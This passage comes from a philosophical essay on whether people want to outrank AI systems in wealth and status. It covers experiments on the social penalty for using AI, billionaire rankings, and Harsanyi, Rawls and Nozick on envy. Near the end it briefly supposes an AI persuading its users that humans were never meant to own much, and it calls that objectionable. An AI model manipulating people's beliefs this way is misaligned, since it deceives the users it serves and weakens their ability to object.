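Humanity's share ranges from 10% to 90%, although every row describes the same world. The ranking among humans also changes, with B nearly as rich as A if we count resources by ownership or benefit, but last if we count them by direction or credit.

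A's case is the simplest. An AI that obeys him is like a very able staff, and people have always readily regarded what a rich man's staff manages as his. But his power may become nominal. If the AI knows far more about investing than he does, he can either approve whatever it suggests or overrule it and usually lose money. At present, professionals in hiring, radiology and pretrial courts seem to overrule AI recommendations too often and make worse decisions as a result. But owners who interfere with a better investor will tend to fall behind owners who don't, so A's arrangement may gradually turn into B's.

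B is in the heiress's position. She can spend what the AI gives her, and her neighbours will probably treat her as rich. But she may not count as powerful, because someone who wants a factory built in their town would do better to persuade the AI.

The AI that serves humanity doesn't raise anyone's rank among humans, because it benefits all three equally and no one can point to it as theirs. It matters mainly on the species reading. If resources belong to whoever benefits from them, its 3,000 units belong to humanity, as a public park does. But the same rule would put humanity's share close to 100% in Banks's Culture, where Yudkowsky thought humans had lost the leading part. Anyone who shares his reaction must be counting something other than benefit, probably who directs the resources or who gets the credit.

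C directs an AI that owns its property outright. If the AI stopped following her instructions, no court would give her the money, so her wealth depends entirely on the AI remaining aligned. People might still treat her as rich while the arrangement lasted, as they once treated a king's favourite. They might also treat her more warily than they would treat an owner, because she could suddenly lose access to the money.

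The choice of rule also affects who the rivals are. On the mixed reading, A's AI is a rival to B if people see it as a separate party with 2,000 units. If they count those units as A's, the AI drops out of the reference group and A becomes a much richer human rival. Counting the units for both A and the AI would make B's position look worse than it is. In the public-good experiment, people contributed more when another participant received the computer's earnings, which suggests that people consider who gets a machine's money and not just the machine itself.

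### Whether people get credit for what their AI does

Researchers have studied credit far more than the other ties, mostly by asking how people judge workers who use AI. In four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*) found that people who used AI at work expected others to think worse of them, and that others did think worse of them.

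*Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, an earlier poster on this research by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), reports that people rated employees who got help from AI as less competent, less diligent and lazier than those who got other help or none. The other sources of help included colleagues and ordinary software, according to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, so the penalty isn't just for needing help. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves were also less likely to hire someone who did.

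Using AI affects a worker's pay as well as people's opinion of them. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 participants. In one, participants imagined hiring a graphic designer to make an advertisement. They offered an average of $48.60 to a designer who worked alone, $35.30 to one who used AI, and $53.60 to one who worked with another designer.

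Human help therefore raised the designer's pay, roughly as Veblen would have expected for a man with an assistant, while AI help lowered it. But participants may simply have thought that two designers had to share the fee, or that a designer with AI would have less to do.

That explanation works less well for another study, in which the work was already finished and the money was real. Kim and colleagues showed 140 people four social media posts and asked them to divide a $1 bonus among the writers. They randomly labelled two of the writers as AI users. The supposed AI users got 35 cents between them and the others got 65. Another 505 people each set a bonus of up to $5 for a single writer. They gave $2.28 on average if they believed the writer had used AI and $3.27 if AI wasn't mentioned.

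Participants also said that AI users deserved less credit, and in the two studies that measured credit, this statistically explained part of the difference in pay. The effect through credit was smaller when the designer's contract guaranteed a $100 bonus than when the bonus was only customary. A legal claim can evidently protect someone's income when other people think they haven't earned it. Owners of AI may likewise keep their wealth but lose some admiration.

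The penalty for using AI depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticised AI use much more for social tasks, where it suggested that the user didn't care, than for writing code or organising schedules. But in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), reviewers of identical code still rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed AI had helped. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

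The penalty for using AI may also fade, since accountants today aren't judged less favorably for using spreadsheets. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as AI tools become standard, whether someone uses them will reveal less about that person. It also finds that colleagues respond to what AI-assisted work achieves as well as to the use of AI.

The experiments are good evidence that people withhold credit from someone whose AI did part of the work, but they reveal little about wealth, because people expect effort from workers but not from investors. The gentlemen Veblen described were honoured for producing nothing, and modern lists of the rich include heirs who have never worked. So if A's AI earns a fortune, people may well count A as rich without thinking him clever. Experimenters don't seem to have tested yet whether owning an impressive AI raises someone's standing, as owning a racehorse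 or a yacht might.

If people care about the status of humanity as a species, who gets credit matters more when they judge humanity by its achievements. If AI systems made all the important discoveries, humans could own every laboratory and still feel that the discoveries weren't theirs.

### When some people own much more AI than others

If an aligned AI's holdings count as its principal's, they also count in comparisons between humans. Humanity's share is then a poor guide to any one person's status. In the next table, AI systems serving A, B and C hold 9,000 units, all of which count as human wealth, so humanity's share is 100% in every row. The figures show each person's wealth as a multiple of the human average.

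| How the AI systems' 9,000 units are divided | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to existing wealth | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Equally | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| All for A | 2.85 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| All for C | 0.15 | 0.09 | 2.76 |

B has 300 units of her own in every row. When all the AI systems serve A, B stays in second place, but her ratio to the average falls from 0.9 to 0.09. If the same 9,000 units belonged to an AI that acted on its own behalf, her ratio would stay at 0.9 on the human-only reading. Even on the mixed reading, which counts that AI as one very rich rival, her ratio would be 0.12.

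So B has lower status when the AI serves her neighbour than when it serves nobody. Transferring the wealth from an independent AI to A would raise humanity's share from 10% to 100% and lower B's standing. On the human-only reading, B and C would have a status reason to oppose the transfer unless they received part of it. They may have much better reasons to support it, since an independent AI could be dangerous and A could be taxed. But in terms of status, they resemble the workers who would rather lose their jobs to robots than to other people, because a fellow human's gain hurts them more than a machine's.

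Ownership of AI companies already affects who outranks whom. Forbes (2026) counted a record 3,428 billionaires with a combined $20.1 trillion, up from $16.1 trillion a year earlier, and said an AI-powered stock market boom had boosted fortunes. According to Scripps News' *Forbes 2026 World's Billionaires List is here* (2026), Elon Musk was first with $839 billion, more than three times the fortune of Google's Larry Page in second place, and seven of the top eight had made their money mainly in technology.

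Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, passed Musk in the wealth rankings in September 2025 after a rise in Oracle's shares added $101 billion to his wealth, according to headlines in Fortune's *Bloomberg Billionaires List*. Days later he had lost $34 billion as fears of an AI bubble grew. These people own shares in companies that build or run AI, which is different from having an AI that holds property for them. Still, nobody proposed excluding the gains from the rankings on the grounds that machines had helped produce them.

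Status rankings might become much harder to change. A widely discussed online essay on capital after AGI argues that AI able to replace human labour would make existing wealth more powerful. Rich people now struggle to turn money into results because talented people are hard to identify and often don't want to be bought. AI workers could be copied, would cost less and wouldn't refuse work that conflicted with their own artistic vision. People who start with only their labour would lose their main way of rising. The essay expects those who own capital when such AI arrives to keep their advantage, so a person might have high status because a relative once worked at OpenAI.

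Some readers of the essay objected that technological upheavals have overturned many arrangements that looked permanent, including those of Roman emperors and medieval lords, and that patient people who save more could slowly overtake impatient ones. Another reader thought the essay had understated the problem, because money might soon buy intelligence, energy and a longer life. People who owned more AI could then outrank others in ability too, and it would be harder for everyone else to console themselves that the rich only have more money.

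According to an author's note added later, many readers wrongly took the essay's main concern to be inequality among humans. It was meant to be about humanity's collective position, the potential for social change and human agency. The essay argues that states and companies treat people well partly because they need people's work, so once AI does that work, powerful institutions have less reason to care about humans, whoever owns the capital.

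The misunderstanding is easy to explain if an AI's holdings count as its owner's. AI is then property, like a factory, and status comparisons are only between humans. In the world the essay describes, humans and their institutions could legally own everything, so humanity's share would be 100% and its position would look secure. The author's worry appears only if we count what people can direct. Most people in that world would own little AI and could no longer strike, and even a generous income would depend on someone else, or some machine, choosing to keep paying it.

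## How much weight a wish to outrank AI deserves

Even if people want to outrank AI, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to keep wealth from AI systems to satisfy them. People who depend on payments that somebody else could stop have a separate reason to worry, which applies even if they don't care about rank.

### Whether wishes about rank cancel out

The simplest reason to ignore wishes about rank is that they cancel out. Suppose each person gains one point for everyone they outrank and loses one for everyone who outranks them. A, the richest of the three humans, has 2 points, B has 0 and C has −2. If C overtakes both A and B, C gains 4 points and A and B lose 2 each. The total is zero whatever the order, so someone who gives all three equal weight has no reason to prefer one order to another.

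Phil Goetz argued that "friendly" AI, meaning AI built to give people what they value, has an impossible task if what they value is being considered better than others, because it can't give that to everyone. One reply was that even people who keep losing status contests might much prefer to lose them in a better world. That seems right, so Goetz's point applies only to people's wishes about rank.

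A wish to outrank AI is different because every human can fulfil it at once. The next table again compares A, B and C with nine AI systems, all equally rich. The world's wealth is fixed, and the humans split their share 5 to 3 to 2.

| Humanity's share | Humans' points against each other | Humans' points against AI systems | AI systems' points against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −27 | 27 |
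| 20% | 0 | −9 | 9 |
| 30% | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| 40% | 0 | 27 | −27 |

If only the humans' points matter, raising humanity's share from 10% to 40% is a gain of 54 points. But the AI systems lose 54 points, so if they care about their own standing and their wishes count equally, the gain and loss cancel out, which removes the reason for a larger human share.

So the case for a larger share depends on three premises: that people want to outrank AI for its own sake, as they do on the mixed and species readings; that this wish is of a kind that deserves weight; and that AI systems have no interest in their own standing, or none that counts. The claim that wishes cancel holds only if a place in the ranking is worth as much to whoever gains it as to whoever loses it.

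That last premise is doubtful. The number of places in a ranking is fixed, but how much people value them needn't add up to a fixed amount. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* points out that the payoffs in game theory are utilities, which measure how much the players value an outcome, and not resources such as money or power. In *A Losing Game*, Drissen argues that competition for positional goods, in the sense of goods whose value depends on how much others have, is hardly ever zero-sum, though some philosophers call it that. She proposes calling it win-lose, meaning that one side can gain only if another loses, but the gain and the loss may differ in size.

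Whether status cancels out in the earlier formula depends on the shape of g. If g is proportional to a person's ratio to the group average, status cancels exactly, because the ratios always add up to the number of members. If g is logarithmic, status doesn't cancel. The logarithms of A's, B's and C's ratios add up to −0.21, but they would add up to zero if all three were equally rich. In that case, concern for status gives a reason for equality among humans.

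If AI systems care about their standing as much as humans do, the same logarithm implies that the human share of wealth that maximizes total status shrinks as the number of AI systems grows. With three humans and nine AI systems, that share is 25%, which is more than the 10% humanity has in the opening case. With 9,000 systems, it is about 0.03%. Counting AI interests could therefore not only cancel the human wish but also give humans a reason to own hardly anything, and anyone able to copy AI systems could strengthen that reason by making more of them.

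People may also mind losing rank more than they enjoy gaining it. Since humans own everything now, a fall in rank would be a loss for them, whereas an AI that had never owned anything would only miss a gain. This favours letting humans keep a large share of wealth for a while, but the argument doesn't apply to people born after the change, who would have lost nothing.

Developers can partly decide whether AI systems care about rank. Ranking below humans would not in itself harm an AI that didn't care, but the AI might still have other uses for the resources that kept humans ahead. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries would get far more well-being from those resources than humans could, and the human wish for rank would have to outweigh that lost well-being too.

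### Harsanyi, Rawls and Nozick

Adding up everyone's wishes assumes that every wish should count. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism in which people's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them. He allowed for mistakes by using the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they survived this correction. He argued that our duties to others rest on goodwill, which cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another out of ill will. He noted that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed.

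Harsanyi didn't discuss wishes to outrank AI, but his view can be extended to them. If AI systems can be hurt, someone who wants them to be poor because he hates them has no claim to our help. If they can't be hurt, the wish has no victim, and Harsanyi's reason for excluding it doesn't apply. The objection from ill will is therefore strongest if AI systems can be hurt, but in that case their own interests might cancel the wish anyway.

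It is hard to know which circumstances we're in. Harsanyi thought we attribute feelings to other people by assuming they react much as we would, after allowing for known differences. He thought we shouldn't treat somebody who looks human as an unfeeling robot until the evidence was overwhelming. But he was relying on how similar humans are to each other, and an AI differs from us in ways we already know about.

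Not all wishes to win are antisocial, either. Harsanyi lists winning a game, having a good job and solving a problem as things a person may want for their own sake rather than for pleasure. A chess player can want to beat an engine without wishing it harm. Harsanyi admitted that a really satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward, so it's unclear exactly how he would have classified a wish to own more than AI does.

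The philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguished envy from resentment. He defined envy as hostility towards other people's greater good even though it takes nothing away from us. An envious person would give something up to deprive them of it. For Rawls, resentment is a moral feeling, and anyone who expresses it must be prepared to show that institutions are unjust or that others have done wrong. On this view, a person who complained that AI systems had got rich by fraud would be expressing resentment, and the merit of the complaint would depend on whether there had been fraud. Harsanyi listed resentment beside malice, so he seems to have meant something else by the word.

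Envy is also the wrong charge while humans still own nearly everything. Rawls uses "grudgingness" for better-off people's wish to keep those below them there. It becomes spite when they deny others benefits that they don't need and can't use themselves. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that a tiny share of a vast economy would give humans most of what they want, and if AI systems could benefit from the rest, then leaving it unused just to stay ahead would come close to spite.

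Rawls thought envy was excusable when a person has so much less than others that it wounds their self-respect, and nobody could reasonably expect them to feel differently. He traced hostile envy to a lack of confidence in one's own worth combined with a sense of powerlessness. It gets worse when people are often reminded of the gap in daily life and see no constructive way to improve their position.

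Humans who worked beside AI systems that outdid them at everything might meet all these conditions. But Rawls measured people's position by their liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and in the opening case everyone is ten times richer. If their rights were also secure, he would probably have thought they had little excuse for envy. People who depended on payments they couldn't influence would have a better excuse.

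Rawls thought it a "great misfortune" for status to depend on relative wealth, because "each man's gain is another's loss". He concluded that a society should instead give people self-respect through basic liberties, which everyone can have equally. Where this didn't fully work, he would let his theory count lost self-respect as part of what the worst-off lack. A fall in standing relative to AI could get some weight this way, but only after other remedies had failed.

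Rawls was thinking of human citizens, and his remedy may not extend to AI. Equal citizenship gives A, B and C a secure position among themselves. If 9,000 AI systems were equal citizens too, the three humans would have three votes out of 9,003.

Robert Nozick, in chapter 8 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, held that people ordinarily base their self-esteem on comparison. According to lecture notes from NYU, he argued that if people differ in fewer ways, they have fewer standards to measure themselves by, most fall short, and envy gets worse. He therefore preferred as much diversity as possible, so that everyone would be good at something. Econlib's *Envy* says he saw envy as hurt self-regard. Someone who is bad at basketball or making money will look for a comparison in which he comes out ahead, such as talent for languages. If the state made all incomes equal, people would compare themselves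 more in other respects.

On Nozick's account, the wish to outrank AI is a wish for self-esteem, which is nothing to be ashamed of. But a diversity of things to be good at helps only if nobody is best at all of them. If AI systems overtook humans in one ability after another, people would have fewer comparisons left that they could win, and they might care more about those that remained, which could include wealth. Nozick's psychology therefore suggests that humanity's share of wealth could become more important to people as AI improves, although he didn't think hurt self-esteem gave anyone a claim on property that others had fairly acquired.

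The NYU notes raise the question of whether self-esteem depends only on comparison. A carpenter can be proud of making a table that doesn't wobble, even without knowing how other people's tables turned out. If much of people's self-esteem is like this, they would lose less of it to AI than Nozick's argument suggests.

### Wanting humanity not to be diminished

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who defend the value of emotions usually make an exception for envy, which they tend to regard as irredeemable. So it matters a good deal whether someone must be envious, grudging or malicious to want humanity to outrank AI.

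A wish about relative position need not involve ill will. Suppose all 300 people in a village speak Welsh. English speakers move into new houses nearby, and after 20 years there are 3,000 people, of whom the same 300 speak Welsh. Nobody has lost the language, and the newcomers are good neighbours. An old villager may still be sad that Welsh is no longer the language of the place. She minds that the share of Welsh speakers has fallen from 100% to 10%, but she doesn't want the newcomers to suffer. Most people would think her wish deserved some consideration, perhaps in schools and on road signs, but not enough to justify keeping the newcomers out.

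One way to tell the motives apart is to imagine a button that would destroy all the AI systems' wealth and leave every human as rich as before. Someone who would press it, and would even pay to do so, is envious by Rawls's definition. If a person wishes humanity still came first but wouldn't press it, they aren't envious, and Harsanyi's reason for leaving out antisocial wishes doesn't apply to them either, so their wish should count for something.

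A wish to outrank AI might not count for much. Even without malice, it has to be weighed against whatever AI systems lose, and it may be weak. The person in the earlier example would give up no more than a tenth of their wealth for a larger human share.

A harder objection is that people can want their own group to rank above others without hating anyone, and still be wrong to want it. Someone might wish members of other races well and still want his own race to own most of the country. We wouldn't give his wish weight just because he meant well, since he would still be treating other people as less than his equals. If AI systems have the moral standing of persons, a wish for humans to own more than they do looks uncomfortably similar. If they don't, the comparison with racism fails, and the villager is the better analogy.

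### Changing the comparison instead of the share

People who feel outranked by AI could also stop comparing themselves with it. If A left the nine AI systems out of his reference group, he would go from 0.6 times the average wealth back to 1.5 times. If he still counted them, humanity's share would have to rise from 10% to 25% to get the same result, which would mean taking 1,500 units from the AI systems. That would also make the humans two and a half times richer, but if status is the only concern, changing the comparison achieves the same result without any transfer of wealth.

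Rawls thought something like this happens by itself in a just society. Like Festinger, he expected people to compare themselves mostly with people like themselves. A society with many separate associations would therefore divide into "noncomparing groups", and differences between these groups would cause little distress. It also helps if the better-off don't show off. Humans and AI systems could become two such groups, especially if AI systems kept their wealth out of sight.

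But choosing one's rivals may not be so easy. Critics of the idea that everyone can be near the top of some hierarchy say that people also rank the hierarchies. The world's best player of an online game may know that most people think less of him than of the hundredth-best tennis player. He could avoid people who care about tennis, but that would limit his life. Similarly, someone who wanted never to be reminded of AI might have to give up a lot of ordinary company and work.

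Even when it works, changing the comparison helps people who want to feel good about themselves, but not people like the old villager. She wants Welsh to be the language of the village, and a pill that stopped her caring would remove her wish without fulfilling it. Harsanyi argues more generally that people often want something to be true of the world more than they want the feelings that come with it. On the species reading, a wish about humanity's share is of this kind.

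How people come to stop comparing themselves with others also matters. Rawls discusses feudal and caste societies, where people supposedly compared themselves only with others of their own rank because they believed that religion or nature had fixed everyone's place. That may have spared them some envy. He rejects it as a solution because a just society can't control envy by spreading false or unfounded beliefs, and because people are not powerless to change their institutions. The same objection would apply to an AI that persuaded its users that humans were never meant to own much, even if its users were happier afterwards.

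Nobody had to deceive chess players for them to stop comparing themselves with engines, and a list of the richest humans could be just as honest if it said that AI systems owned more. Chess players risk little by ignoring engines, but people who stopped paying attention to how much AI systems owned might not notice until too late that they had lost the power to object.
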